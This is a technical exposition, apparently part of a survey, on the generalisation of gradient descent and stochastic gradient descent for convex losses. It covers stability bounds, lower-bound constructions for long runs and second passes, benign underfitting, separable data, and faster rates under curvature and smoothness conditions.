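In low dimension, GD with small steps may do better than the upper bounds suggest. Take n = 10,000, d = 1,000, a million steps and η = 0.0001. Then η√T and d/n are both 0.1, so the upper bounds from stability and from the ERM theorem are both of order 0.1. The lower bound multiplies the two factors and gives 0.01. Livni asks which gives the true rate. If the lower bound does, then low dimension and a stable step size together reduce the error more than either does alone, and GD is better than the worst ERM in this range.

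### Training for longer

The stability upper bound on the excess risk has three terms,

η√T + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n,

and the lower bounds so far match only the first two. The third is at most η√T as long as T ≤ n², so for runs of up to n² steps the upper and lower bounds agree for every step size.

For longer runs with smaller steps, the term ηT/n becomes the largest, which suggests that GD overfits if it trains for too long, however small its steps. Until 2026 there was little evidence that this happens on the unit ball. Amir and colleagues showed in 2021 that the excess risk is at least of order 1 − 4^n/(ηT), in a dimension exponential in n. This bound is positive only when ηT exceeds 4^n, which is about 10^60 for 100 examples.

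Burla and Livni closed most of that gap in February 2026. One of their results follows from the ERM theorem. The optimisation error of GD is below order n^(−1.5) once ηT is of order n^1.5, as long as η√T is small. On their hard problem, every parameter with an empirical risk this small has a constant excess risk, so GD must overfit. For 10,000 examples, an ηT of about a million is enough, up to constants, instead of 4^10,000.

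For shorter runs, they follow the iterates themselves. For every ηT above √n, there is a problem in dimension 6n on which projected GD has, with probability at least 1/2,

excess risk of order at least min{√(ηT/n^1.5), 1}.

The problem is almost the same as in the ERM theorem, with a message m, a code part u and a link function that takes the maximum of a(m·s) − b(u·G(s)) over all sign strings s.

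At the first step, u does not move, and m moves to η/n times the record of the sample (+1 for each absent example, −1 or less for each one present). The link has a kink at the origin, where the proof takes its subgradient to be zero. From the second step on, the maximum in the link is attained at the string s that agrees with the signs of m, and s is the name of the bad point.

At every step, the code part then moves about ηb towards the bad point. The link also pulls each entry of m back by ηa, but a is only about 0.3/n and the linear term in the loss pushes the entry outwards by at least η/n, so the message keeps growing with the same signs. Its regulariser stops the growth when ηt is of order √n, by which point its entries are of order 1/√n.

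So GD moves u in a straight line for all T steps, so that u ends about bηT from the origin. As before, this movement raises Feldman's part of the loss only on examples outside the sample. The excess risk is proportional to bηT, which is why Burla and Livni want b to be as large as possible.

The link limits how large b can be. As u moves towards G(s), the term −b u·G(s) lowers the value of the correct string by up to b²ηT. If this drop becomes too large, a different string wins the maximum and the pull changes direction. As in the ERM theorem, a single wrong sign costs a string order n^(−1.5). The correct string stays ahead as long as b²ηT is below that order. Hence b can be of order 1/√(ηT·n^1.5), and u travels

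bηT = √(ηT/n^1.5).

With 10,000 examples and ηT = 10,000, b is about 0.00001 and u travels a distance of about 0.1.

The condition ηT > √n comes from the early steps, when the message is small. Its entries are then of order ηt/n, so a wrong sign makes a difference of only about ηt/n², while the drop is b²ηt. The correct string is selected if b is at most of order 1/n, and the formula for b satisfies this exactly when ηT is at least of order √n. No quantity in this construction is smaller than a fixed power of 1/n, so unlike the two memories above, it does not rely on extreme precision.

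### Where the bounds meet

In the table, n = 10,000, L = 1, constants are dropped, and the steps are assumed to be small enough that η√T is negligible. The older lower bound is the larger of 1/(ηT) and the 1/√n bound that applies to every algorithm.

| ηT | Upper bound | Lower bound before 2026 | Lower bound now | Do they meet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes, as for all ηT ≤ √n |
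| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | no, a factor of 3 apart |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | no, a factor of 10 apart |
| 1,000,000 | 100 (vacuous) | 0.01 | 1 | yes, the error is a constant |

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is widest at ηT = n, where they differ by a factor of n^(1/4). Beyond that, the upper bound is vacuous, and the lower bound reaches the range of the loss at ηT = n^1.5. As with Livni's theorem, the proven constants are much smaller than one would expect from the table. At ηT = 1,000,000, the excess risk that the proof guarantees for a 1-Lipschitz loss is at most about 0.0001, which is less than the 0.002 from the two biased coins.

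Reaching this range also takes an enormous number of steps. With ηT = 10,000, the term η√T falls to 0.01 only after 10^12 steps, each of which uses all 10,000 examples. In any practical run at this sample size, the kinks do more damage than the length of training.

The new lower bound implies that GD achieves the optimal 1/√n rate on all convex Lipschitz problems only if ηT is of order √n. If ηT is smaller, GD has not had time to reach the minimum, and the error 1/(ηT) exceeds 1/√n. If ηT is larger, the term √(ηT/n^1.5) exceeds 1/√n. Early stopping is therefore necessary in the worst case.

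It is less clear how fast the error grows after that. To reach ηT/n, a construction of this kind would need a steady pull of strength 1/n towards the bad point. Burla and Livni's pull has that strength at ηT = √n, but it has to be weaker in longer runs, or the link would misread the message. Their rate may be the true one, or a better link may exist. Their ICML 2026 slides still list the gap between √(ηT/n^1.5) and ηT/n as open.

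In 2024, Livni asked whether GD can generalise in every dimension even when ηT/n is at least a constant, which makes the stability bound useless. The answer is now no for ηT of order n^1.5 or more, but GD may still generalise in every dimension when ηT is between n and n^1.5. At ηT = n, the lower bound is only n^(−1/4), which goes to zero as n grows, and no known problem keeps the excess risk of GD above a positive constant there when η√T is small.

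## Why does one pass of stochastic gradient descent succeed where a second can fail?

On the problems where full-batch GD overfits, one pass of SGD with η = 1/(L√n) still has an expected excess risk of at most L/√n. The proof takes a few lines and relies on SGD not having used the current example before, rather than on stability. That condition stops holding at the first step of the second pass.

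### The regret argument

Let step t of the pass use example z_t and start from w_t, with w_1 = 0, and let g_t be a subgradient of f(·, z_t) at w_t. The calculation that bounds the optimisation error of GD also works when the loss changes at every step. For any fixed w in the unit ball,

f(w_t, z_t) − f(w, z_t) ≤ g_t·(w_t − w) ≤ (‖w_t − w‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − w‖²)/(2η) + ηL²/2.

Summing over the n steps gives

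Σ_t f(w_t, z_t) − Σ_t f(w, z_t) ≤ 1/(2η) + ηL²n/2.

The left side is called the regret, a term from online learning, where a learner must choose w_t before seeing z_t. The regret compares the learner's total loss with that of a single parameter w. The bound involves no probability and holds for every sequence of examples, including one that an adversary picks.

Probability enters only now. The parameter w_t depends on z_1, …, z_{t−1} and nothing else, so z_t is a fresh example for it, and E f(w_t, z_t) = E F(w_t). Take w to be w°, the minimiser of the population risk, for which E f(w°, z_t) = F(w°). Dividing by n and using convexity to pass to the average iterate yields

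expected excess risk ≤ 1/(2ηn) + ηL²/2,

which equals L/√n at η = 1/(L√n). This 1983 guarantee of Nemirovsky and Yudin still stands, and its rate is optimal.

This proof does not use the empirical risk. In a second pass the regret bound still holds, but w_t already depends on z_t, so the loss f(w_t, z_t) no longer estimates the population risk of w_t.

The argument needs only the population risk to be convex, not each loss, because the expected value of g_t given the past is a subgradient of F. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021) use this wider setting to construct a problem that SGD solves but methods that minimise the training loss do not. Their loss is y‖(w − e_1) ⊙ x‖, where x is a vector of random bits, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and y is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The population risk is lowest at e_1. With more than 2^n coordinates, there is a constant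 probability that some coordinate of x is 0 in every example with y = +1 and 1 in every example with y = −1. A parameter that is large in that coordinate has a training loss of about −0.4, and a regulariser strong enough to prevent this also pulls the minimiser away from e_1.

Extending this idea, they prove that for every regulariser chosen in advance, there is a problem of this kind on which the regularised minimiser has constant excess risk. On another, GD has excess risk of order at least n^(−5/12) for every step size and number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is 0.02 with 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 for one pass of SGD.

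### A training error that never comes down

For convex losses with kinks, the stability bound for one pass at η = 1/√n is vacuous. A sharper analysis cannot fix this, because the generalisation gap itself can stay constant as n grows. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) constructed a problem on which one-pass SGD has an optimal population risk but its empirical risk exceeds the minimum by a constant.

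Each example is a long vector z of bits, and each bit is 1 with a tiny probability δ. The main part of the loss is ‖z ⊙ w‖. Its expectation is at most √δ on the unit ball, so the population risk is almost zero there. A further term uses spare coordinates to record which positions have been 1 in every example so far, and its subgradient makes SGD lower w by η at one of those positions at each step.

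When n = 4, step 3 of SGD lowers a position whose bits in examples 1 to 4 are 1, 1, 0, 0. Examples 1 and 2 have a 1 there, so their losses rise, but SGD never uses them again. Examples 3 and 4 have a 0, so nothing pushes the position back up. Steps 2 and 4 likewise lower positions with bits 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 0. After the pass, the losses on the four examples are η√3, η√2, η and 0.

For general n the loss on example i is about η√(n − i), which averages to about (2/3)η√n, or 0.67 at η = 1/√n. This is possible because some of the exponentially many positions start with a long run of ones, and because δ is so small that a position chosen using past examples will very probably be 0 in all later ones.

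The training error of one-pass SGD can thus be far above the population risk, but the reverse cannot happen for convex losses. Koren and colleagues derive this from regularised ERM, whose expected population risk is at least F(w°). With λ = 2L/√n, its expected gap and its optimisation error are each at most L/√n. For the plain ERM ŵ, this gives

E[F_S(w°) − F_S(ŵ)] ≤ 2L/√n.

On average, then, no parameter can beat w° on the training data by more than order 1/√n. The output of one-pass SGD has a population risk close to F(w°), so its empirical risk cannot be much below its population risk. The excess risk is the sum of the gap, the optimisation error and a comparison term. On the hard problem, the gap is about −0.67 and the optimisation error about +0.67, so they cancel almost exactly. Koren and colleagues show that if the individual losses need not be convex, the gap can also be large and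 positive, of order η²n for η up to 1/√n.

The expected generalisation gap is an average measure of stability, so a constant gap means that SGD is unstable even on average over samples, not just that it fails to be uniformly stable. Adding a regulariser does not help much. With λ-strongly convex losses and step sizes 1/(λt), the gap can still be of order 1/(λ√n). Reducing it to 1/√n requires a constant λ, which worsens the population risk.

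### Fewer dimensions

The 2022 construction needs at least 2^(4n log n) dimensions, which is more than 10^500 for 100 examples. In January 2024, Schliserman and colleagues reduced this to order n², using the same kind of differentiable loss that they built for GD.

In May 2025, Vansover-Hager and colleagues reached a dimension of order n log n. They use Feldman's marked points, each of which has a hill in a given example with probability only 1/(4n²). There are so many points that some have a hill in each of the first n/16 examples and, with probability at least 1/2, SGD can reach one that has no hill in any later example. SGD stays at the origin for n/16 steps and then moves to that point. Every early example has a hill there and fresh examples almost never do, so the gap is again of order η√n.

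The dimension cannot fall much further, because uniform convergence rules out a large gap when d is well below n.

Reducing the required dimension from order n² to order n log n matters only for large samples because the constants are big. With 10,000 examples, the two constructions need dimensions within a factor of about two of each other. With a million, the older construction needs about 2 trillion dimensions and the newer one fewer than 30 billion. The newer proof's lower bound on training error at η = 1/√n is also less than 0.003, so it exceeds 1/√n only for samples in the hundreds of thousands or more.

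### The same effect in least squares

A simpler problem shows why good predictions can come with a bad fit. Ranade and Sahai (*The Fourth Quadrant*, 2026) study linear regression with squared loss on idealised data. Every training vector contains the same signal, a coordinate of size √γ, plus its own noise vector of squared length d, which is perpendicular to all the others. Every training label is 1. Test points have the same signal direction but random noise.

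To learn the right coefficient for the signal, SGD must add large multiples of the training vectors to its weights. Each multiple also adds that example's private noise, which hardly affects predictions on fresh points but pushes the prediction on the example itself far past its label. With n = 100, d = 50,000, γ = 100 and η = 0.0002, one pass gives a test error of 0.07 and a training error of about 24. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1 on both. The training error rises throughout the pass while the test error falls.

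With the same step size, a second pass makes both training and test error worse. Each update multiplies the error on its own example by 1 − η(γ + d), which is about −9. In the first pass, that error is at most 1 in size before the update. By the second pass, it has grown to nearly 10 on the earliest examples, and another update multiplies its size by about 9 again. A step size of 0.00001 would avoid this, but the test error after one pass would then be barely lower than that of predicting 0.

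Squared loss is smooth, with β = γ + d = 50,100 here, but the usual stability bound requires η ≤ 2/β ≈ 0.00004. The step size that succeeds is about five times larger, so the bound does not cover it. The example also falls outside the bounded Lipschitz setting, so a worst-case theorem for that setting needs a different construction.

### What a second pass can do

Vansover-Hager and colleagues proved that theorem in the same 2025 paper, and it still stands. Run SGD without replacement for K ≥ 2 passes, a total of T = Kn steps. For every η and every n ≥ 24 there are a data distribution and a 4-Lipschitz convex loss on the unit ball in 512n + 1 dimensions such that, with probability at least 1/2,

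excess risk of order at least min{η√T + 1/(ηT), 1}.

The lower bound holds whether the examples are shuffled once, reshuffled before each pass, or permuted in any other way. It covers the last iterate, the average of all iterates and the average over any final stretch, whichever subgradients SGD receives. The upper bound from stability is of the same order for up to n passes, so the rate is tight in that range.

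With η = 1/√n, the excess risk is at most of order 1/√n after one pass, but it can be of constant order after two. A smaller step size reduces this increase but does not eliminate it. The table gives the worst-case excess risk for n = 10,000, with constants dropped.

| Passes | Worst case with η = 0.01 | Best constant η | Worst case with best η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.08 |
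| 10 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

Stochastic gradient descent run for two passes, with η tuned for two, can do eight times worse than if it stops after one. It takes n passes to recover the one-pass guarantee.

The proof reuses Feldman's loss functions. With probability above 1/2, there is a marked point u₀ near which none of the sampled functions rises. The origin lies on the flat part of every function, so SGD stays there for the entire first pass. By the end of that pass it has processed every example, so a subgradient rule that may depend on past examples can compute u₀.

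In the second pass this rule makes SGD move blocks of coordinates towards u₀, and after n/3 steps it is at a distance of order η√n. As in Livni's problem for GD, the training loss stays flat, but the loss rises on the half of all fresh examples that have a hill at u₀. For longer runs, Livni's staircase lets SGD reuse coordinates until the distance is of order η√T. The term 1/(ηT) comes from a separate problem on which SGD is too slow.

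Vansover-Hager and colleagues then use Livni's reduction for GD to turn this rule into an ordinary loss. The constants are again small, and for two passes at η = 1/√n the proof gives a lower bound on the excess risk of at most about 0.006. The one-pass upper bound for a 4-Lipschitz loss, 4/√n, falls below this value only when n exceeds about 400,000.

### Why the first pass is immune

The regret bound rules out any such construction within the first pass. Suppose SGD has processed half the examples and moves towards a marked point where none of them has a hill. Each remaining example has a hill at that point with probability 1/2, and the gradients of those that do push SGD back. A rule can identify a point that no remaining step will penalise only after SGD has processed the last example.

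During the first pass, a rule can lead SGD only to points that are bad for the examples it has already used, which raises the training error without changing the population risk. SGD succeeds in the first pass at the usual step size, although the stability bounds are vacuous there. The bounds become tight from the end of the second pass.

### Drawing examples with replacement

If SGD draws a random index at every step, it takes longer to process the whole sample. By the coupon collector's argument, it has drawn every example at least once with probability about 1/2 after n log n steps, or about 92,000 steps for n = 10,000. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that the same lower bound, η√T + 1/(ηT), holds with probability at least 1/4 from order n log n steps onwards.

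Koren and colleagues proved in 2022 that SGD with replacement still succeeds after only n steps, with excess risk of order 1/√n, even though many of its draws are repeats. At step t the drawn example is new with probability at least 1 − (t − 1)/n, so early steps behave as in a first pass. The output is a weighted average of the iterates whose weights fall linearly towards zero, so later steps count for less. To handle the repeated examples, the proof uses the bound on how far any parameter can beat w° on a sample. These two theorems leave open what happens between n and about n log n steps.

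Sampling with or without replacement also affects how fast SGD fits the training data. With random draws, nK steps bring the training error down to order 1/√(nK). Shuffled passes can be slower when the losses have kinks. Koren and colleagues prove that the worst-case training error after K shuffled passes is at least of order n^(−1/4)K^(−3/4) for every step size up to 1/√(2nK). With a new shuffle before each pass and a suitable step size, it is at most of order n^(−1/4)K^(−1/2). For a single pass over 10,000 examples, both bounds are 0.1, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 for random draws.

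### During the second pass

The theorem applies from the end of the second pass, and nobody knows exactly how quickly the risk rises before that. Convexity gives a simple limit for the average of all iterates. After s steps of the second pass, the average consists of n iterates whose own average has expected excess risk at most L/√n, and s others whose excess risk is at most 2L. So its expected excess risk is at most

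L/√n + 2Ls/n.

For s = √n, which is 100 steps out of 10,000, this is 3L/√n, so reusing a few examples does little harm to the full average. But in the hard problem for two passes, the last iterate reaches the bad point about a third of the way through the second pass. Vansover-Hager and colleagues expect that finding the true rate in between will take new techniques, because the regret argument needs independent examples and the stability bounds are still vacuous there.

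They also ask whether a second shuffled pass can do such damage when the gap is small at every parameter, as it is for linear predictors of bounded length with a Lipschitz loss, including the nonsmooth hinge loss. For draws with replacement, the bounds above show that it cannot. The training error is at most 1/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 and the gap is at most of order 1/√n, so at η = 1/√n the excess risk stays at order 1/√n for any number of steps T ≥ n.

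### Smooth losses

When the losses are smooth and η ≤ 2/β, the term η√T disappears from the stability bound. For SGD with random indices and η = 1/(L√n), the upper bound on the excess risk after K passes' worth of steps is

(L/√n)·(1/(2K) + 1/2 + K).

With n = 10,000 and L = 1, that is 0.0275 after two passes and 0.11 after ten. The second pass cannot cause the sudden collapse that can occur when the loss has kinks. Choosing a smaller η for the planned number of passes avoids even this gradual rise. For smooth losses the gap is also small after one pass, so the high training error of the hard problems cannot occur at this step size.

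It is an open question, for SGD as for GD, whether the risk grows with K at a fixed step size on bounded domains. The lower bounds of order ηT/n require an unbounded domain, and Burla and Livni's lower bound for long runs requires a loss with kinks.

### Extra passes with a held-out set

In practice, people usually make several passes and watch the loss on held-out data. Kale and colleagues analyse a version of this that splits the sample in half and runs SGD on one half, in a fixed order, with step size 1/√(nj) in pass j. After each pass, the algorithm stores the average of all iterates so far. It outputs the stored average with the lowest loss on the other half.

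The output is never much worse than that of one pass over n/2 examples, because the average after the first pass is among the candidates and choosing by held-out loss adds an error of only order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even on the hard problems above, where later averages would have higher held-out loss, so the procedure would choose an early one. However, the model trains on only half the data.

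Further passes can also help. Kale and colleagues construct a problem on which one pass with its best step size has excess risk of order 1/√n, while k passes reach order 1/√(nk). Part of the problem is deterministic and slow to optimise, so more steps reduce the error. In the rest, each example contains k independent pieces, and a control variable that grows during training exposes a new piece in each pass. Every pass therefore uses fresh data, which makes the construction very favourable to multiple passes.

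Linear regression is a less artificial example. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) compares one pass with many passes when the labels carry noise of variance σ². For any schedule of step sizes, one pass can have an excess risk of at least order κσ²d/n, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the population risk. Many passes with a suitable schedule achieve σ²d/(2n). If κ = 100, one pass may need 100 times as many examples, up to constants, to reach the same accuracy.

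## When can the rate be faster than one over the square root of n?

The two-coin argument that rules out rates faster than 1/√n uses the loss −Lzw. This loss has no curvature, and its gradient has length L everywhere, even at the best parameter. The excess risk can fall like 1/n if each example's gradient vanishes at the best parameter, or if the loss curves upwards. If both hold, it can fall like 1/n².

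### Small losses have small gradients

Suppose that a loss is non-negative and β-smooth on the whole space. A gradient step of size 1/β lowers it by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β), and it cannot fall below zero, so

‖∇f(w, z)‖² ≤ 2β f(w, z).

A loss with the self-bounding property has a small gradient wherever its value is small. For example, when a prediction misses by 0.01 and ‖x‖ = 1, the squared loss ½(w·x − y)² has a gradient of length 0.01, while the absolute loss has a gradient of length 1 because of its kink.

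Uniform stability cannot use this property, since it takes the worst case over samples and test points. Lei and Ying therefore introduced on-average stability, the averaged distance that also appeared in the analysis of SGD with momentum. With S^(i) again the sample in which a fresh example replaces z_i, it equals τ, where

τ² = E[(1/n) Σ_i ‖A(S) − A(S^(i))‖²].

The expected generalisation gap is the average over i of E[f(A(S^(i)), z_i) − f(A(S), z_i)]. Smoothness bounds each difference by the gradient at A(S) times the distance moved, plus β/2 times the squared distance. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the self-bounding property gives

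expected gap ≤ τ√(2β E F_S(A(S))) + βτ²/2.

If τ is of order 1/√n and the training loss is of order 1/n, both terms are of order 1/n. The usual argument instead multiplies the distance by L, which gives a bound of order only 1/√n.

It remains to bound τ for SGD. As before, only a step that draws the replaced example can push two runs apart, here by at most η times the sum of two gradient lengths. The self-bounding property turns these lengths into losses, and for T ≤ n the result is

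τ² ≤ (16eβη²/n) Σ_t E F_S(w_t).

The training losses along the run replace L² in the stability bound, so the bound is smaller for a run that reduces its training loss quickly. This is consistent with the trade-off between speed and stability in accelerated methods, which concerns the worst case over all losses.

In a realisable problem, where the best parameter w° has zero loss on every example, the sum of these losses stays bounded however long the run is. Expanding the square shows that a step on example z_i with η ≤ 1/(2β) lowers ‖w_t − w°‖² by at least η f(w_t, z_i). This squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't become negative, so the expected training losses add up to at most 1/η. Hence τ² ≤ 16eβη/n, and the average iterate has a training loss of at most 1/(ηT).

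With β = 1, η = 1/2 and one pass over 10,000 examples, τ² is at most 0.0022 and the training loss is at most 0.0002. The expected population risk is then at most 0.0022. With the same step size and L = 1, the uniform stability bound 2ηL²T/n equals 1. Lei and Ying observe that this older bound gives a rate of 1/√n at best, even when the smallest population risk is zero.

Their rate of 1/n still holds with a little noise, as long as F(w°) is at most of order 1/n. If F(w°) is a constant, their bound returns to 1/√n. The gain is smaller when the loss is only partly smooth. For the hinge loss raised to the power 1.5, whose gradient is continuous but not Lipschitz, the realisable rate is n^(−3/4) after n^(4/3) steps. With 10,000 examples and constants dropped, that is 0.001 after about 215,000 steps. For the hinge loss itself, the bound shows no gain from low noise.

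The same approach works for other optimisers. *Learning Theory of the SVRG* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) applies it to a variant of SGD that corrects each random gradient using a full gradient computed only occasionally. The resulting stability bounds also contain a sum of training losses along the run.

### Training for longer on a realisable problem

No algorithm can achieve a rate faster than 1/n on all smooth realisable problems, because a sample may miss a rare example. Consider two problems in which an example has zero loss with probability 1 − 1/n. Otherwise, its loss is ½(w − 1)² in the first problem and ½(w + 1)² in the second. With probability about 0.37, the sample contains no rare example and is therefore identical in both problems. Any output then has excess risk at least 1/(2n) on average over the two problems, so one of them has an expected excess risk of at least about 0.18/n.

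For SGD with any number of steps, the bound of Lei and Ying is of order

1/(ηT) + η/n + ηT/n².

Zhang and colleagues, whose ηT/n lower bound for problems with noise appeared in the section on smooth losses, also studied the realisable case. They derive a similar upper bound for GD, 1/(ηT) + 1/n + ηT/n², from the work of Nikolakakis and co-authors. They also prove a lower bound with the same three terms for both algorithms when ηT is at most of order n.

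When ηT is at most n, the first term of the upper bound is the largest of the three, so a lower bound only has to match that term up to a constant. A one-dimensional problem with the loss (w − 1)²/(2ηT) on every example does this. The problem is realisable, and GD still has a loss of order 1/(ηT) after T steps.

For longer runs, the upper bound grows as ηT/n², but the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues is only 1/(ηT) + 1/n. With n = 10,000 and ηT = 1,000,000, the upper bound is 0.01 and the lower bound is about 0.0001. At ηT = n² the upper bound is a constant. If this bound were tight, GD could overfit completely even without noise in the data.

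Zhang and colleagues conjecture that GD and SGD keep an excess risk of order 1/n as ηT goes to infinity. They prove this in two special cases, one of which is a one-dimensional parameter. There, each step multiplies w_t − w° by 1 − ηh, where h is a curvature between 0 and β. For η ≤ 1/β this factor lies between 0 and 1, so the parameter approaches w° from one side. The population risk therefore never rises, and it stays at order 1/n once it reaches that order.

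The one-dimensional proof does not extend to several dimensions. A step still never moves the parameter further from w°, but it can raise the population risk even when it brings the parameter closer, because the risk may be steeper in some directions than in others.

The other case is linear regression with noiseless labels y = x·w° and bounded x, in any dimension. The iterates stay within a bounded distance of the origin, and Srebro and co-authors proved in 2010 that linear predictors of bounded length with a small training loss also have a small population risk. Together these bound the population risk by 1/(ηT) + (log n)³/n for every T. The logarithm matters at ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 examples, (log n)³/n is 0.08 and 1/√n is 0.01, and the first is smaller only above about 25 million examples.

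Neither case covers general convex losses in high dimension, where an arbitrary ERM can fail even without noise. The 2009 example ½Σ z(i)w(i)² is smooth and realisable, yet it has an empirical minimiser with excess risk 1/4. A proof of the conjecture would have to show that GD avoids such points. For a fixed dimension, *Convex SGD* (2024) proves a bound for smooth, Lipschitz convex losses that stays finite as T goes to infinity, even with noise. This bound depends on d, so it does not settle the high-dimensional question.

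### Separable data

In linear classification, the loss can have infimum zero without any parameter attaining it. Let z be the vector x multiplied by its label ±1, scaled so that ‖z‖ ≤ 1. The data are separable with margin θ > 0 if some unit vector u satisfies u·z ≥ θ for every example. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w·z)) then tends to zero as w grows in the direction of u, but is positive for every w.

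Without projection, the GD parameter therefore keeps growing. Soudry and co-authors showed in 2018 that the parameter's direction converges to that of the classifier with the largest margin. This explains why the predictions stay accurate, but the convergence is so slow that the resulting guarantees hold only after a number of steps exponential in n.

Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, gave a stability-based explanation that applies much earlier in training. It needs a stronger form of self-bounding, which the logistic loss satisfies because its gradient is at most the loss itself, whereas the gradient of a general smooth loss is at most of the order of the square root of the loss.

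We compare GD with a reference point r·u, where r is large enough that the loss there is at most ε on every example. For the logistic loss, r = log(1/ε)/θ is large enough. For η ≤ 1/(2β), expanding the square as before shows that η times the sum of the training losses is at most r² + 2ηTε. Choosing ε so that ηTε = r² makes this bound 3r².

Now replace one example. At each step, the two runs separate by at most η/n times the sum of two gradient lengths, and these are at most the corresponding losses. Averaged over samples and replaced examples, the distance after T steps is at most 2/n times 3r². Since the logistic loss is 1-Lipschitz here,

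expected gap ≤ 6r²/n.

The bound depends on T only through r, which grows like log T. With n = 10,000, θ = 0.5, η = 2 and T = 10,000, r is about 10.4 and the gap is at most 0.065. A run 100 times longer raises this bound to 0.18, while the bound 2ηL²T/n rises from 4 to 400. If the gradients were only of order √f, the sum of η√F_S could reach order r√(ηT), and squaring the resulting distance would bring back the term ηT/n² from the realisable bound.

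How fast r grows depends on the tail of the loss, meaning how quickly it falls to zero for confident correct predictions. If the loss falls like x^(−α), reaching ε takes a parameter of length ε^(−1/α)/θ, which is much longer than log(1/ε)/θ. With the margin held constant, the excess risk of GD after T steps with constant η is then of order

T^(−α/(2+α)) + T^(2/(2+α))/n.

The best choice is T = n. For α = 1 and 10,000 examples, both terms are 0.046 at T = n, but the second grows to 1 after a million steps. For the logistic loss, the corresponding bound is (log T)²(1/T + 1/n), and its second term is only 0.019 after a million steps. Tails that fall faster than exponentially do not improve the bound, because the stability part gets worse.

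These rates are close to the best possible. *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Schliserman and Koren, 2023) proves upper bounds for every smooth loss with a given tail, using the theorem of Srebro and co-authors instead of stability. It shows that the norm of GD's parameter vector is at most 4r, and it proves lower bounds that match the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors in n, unless the tail decays more slowly than any polynomial.

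Their hard problem for long runs has three possible examples:

- a common one, (1, 0, 0);
- a less common one, (−1/2, 3θ, 0);
- a rare one with probability 1/n, (0, −1/8, 1/4 + 4θ).

The first two examples point in nearly opposite directions, so GD can fit both only by making its second coordinate large, of order r. If the rare example is missing from the sample, the third coordinate stays at zero, and GD's score on the rare example is −1/8 times the second coordinate. GD therefore misclassifies it by a wide margin. The loss is quadratic for mistakes, so this error produces a loss of order βr² with probability 1/n.

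The logistic loss grows linearly for large mistakes, so the risk on this example would be only of order r/n. The upper bounds do not improve for Lipschitz losses, and Schliserman and Koren leave open whether the actual risk does.

For the logistic loss, the share of misclassified points can stay low as T goes to infinity even while the loss on new data rises, because the predictions on a few misclassified points become ever more confident. For polynomial tails, early stopping may improve accuracy as well as loss. The 2022 paper compares its guarantee at T = n, of order n^(−α/(α+2)), with the guarantee for the direction that GD eventually reaches, n^(−(α−1)/(α+1)). For α = 2 and 10,000 examples, these rates are 0.01 and 0.046.

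### Curvature, with high probability

When every loss is λ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz, the ERM has an expected excess risk of at most 2L²/(λn). By Markov's inequality, the excess risk is then at most 2L²/(λδn) with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. The general high-probability theorems depend on δ only through log(1/δ), but their sampling term shrinks no faster than 1/√n.

The way around this is to apply those theorems to the excess loss f(w, z) − f(w°, z) instead of the loss. Near w° the excess loss is small, so its average over the sample fluctuates little. The Bernstein condition makes this precise. It requires, for some constant B and every w,

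Var_z[f(w, z) − f(w°, z)] ≤ B·(F(w) − F(w°)).

Strongly convex Lipschitz losses satisfy the Bernstein condition with B = 2L²/λ, because the variance of the excess loss is at most L²‖w − w°‖² and strong convexity bounds ‖w − w°‖² by 2/λ times the excess risk.

Let X be the excess risk of the ERM. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of w°, so X is at most the generalisation gap of the excess loss. A concentration theorem whose sampling term uses the variance then gives, up to constants,

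X ≤ γ log(1/δ) + √(B X log(1/δ)/n) + M log(1/δ)/n,

where M now bounds the excess loss. The unknown X appears on both sides, but √(bX) ≤ X/2 + b/2, so the middle term contributes only order B log(1/δ)/n. Since γ, B/n and M/n are all of order L²/(λn), the whole bound is of order L² log(1/δ)/(λn).

*Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) was the first paper to combine stability with this condition, but its bound has an extra factor of log n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen later removed that factor in *Algorithmic Stability I*, using their concentration theorem for doubly centred sums. For n = 10,000, L = 1, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 from Markov's inequality, 0.042 from the 2021 paper and 0.0046 without the log factor.

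The log-free rate is tight, including its dependence on δ, when λ is of order √(log(1/δ)/n) or more. In the regularised fair-coin problem, with loss −zw/2 + (λ/2)w², the ERM has excess risk exactly z̄²/(8λ) when it is not clipped to the domain. With probability about δ, up to a constant in the exponent, z̄² exceeds a constant times log(1/δ)/n.

*Algorithmic Stability I* also replaces strong convexity with a weaker assumption, that F_S grows at least quadratically with distance from its set of minimisers, which may contain more than one point. An optimisation error of ε adds at most L√(2ε/λ) to the excess risk. For non-smooth losses, a weighted projected subgradient method guarantees excess risk of order (L²/λ)(log(1/δ)/n + 1/√T). Reducing the 1/√T term to 1/n takes about n² steps, as many as the stability bound for GD requires without curvature.

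### From 1/n to 1/n²

To go below 1/n, one needs smoothness as well, and an argument about gradients instead of losses. A function F satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition with constant μ if, at every w,

F(w) − min F ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2μ).

Every λ-strongly convex function has this property with μ = λ, which follows from minimising both sides of the strong convexity inequality over v. Some functions that are not strongly convex also have it. For example, w₁²/2 in two dimensions is flat along w₂ but has the property with μ = 1.

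The bound on excess risk depends on the squared norm of the population gradient, so a population gradient of order 1/n implies an excess risk of order 1/n². An unconstrained ERM w_S has zero empirical gradient, so its population gradient equals the generalisation gap of the gradient, ∇F(w_S) − ∇F_S(w_S). Stability can bound this gap as it does for losses.

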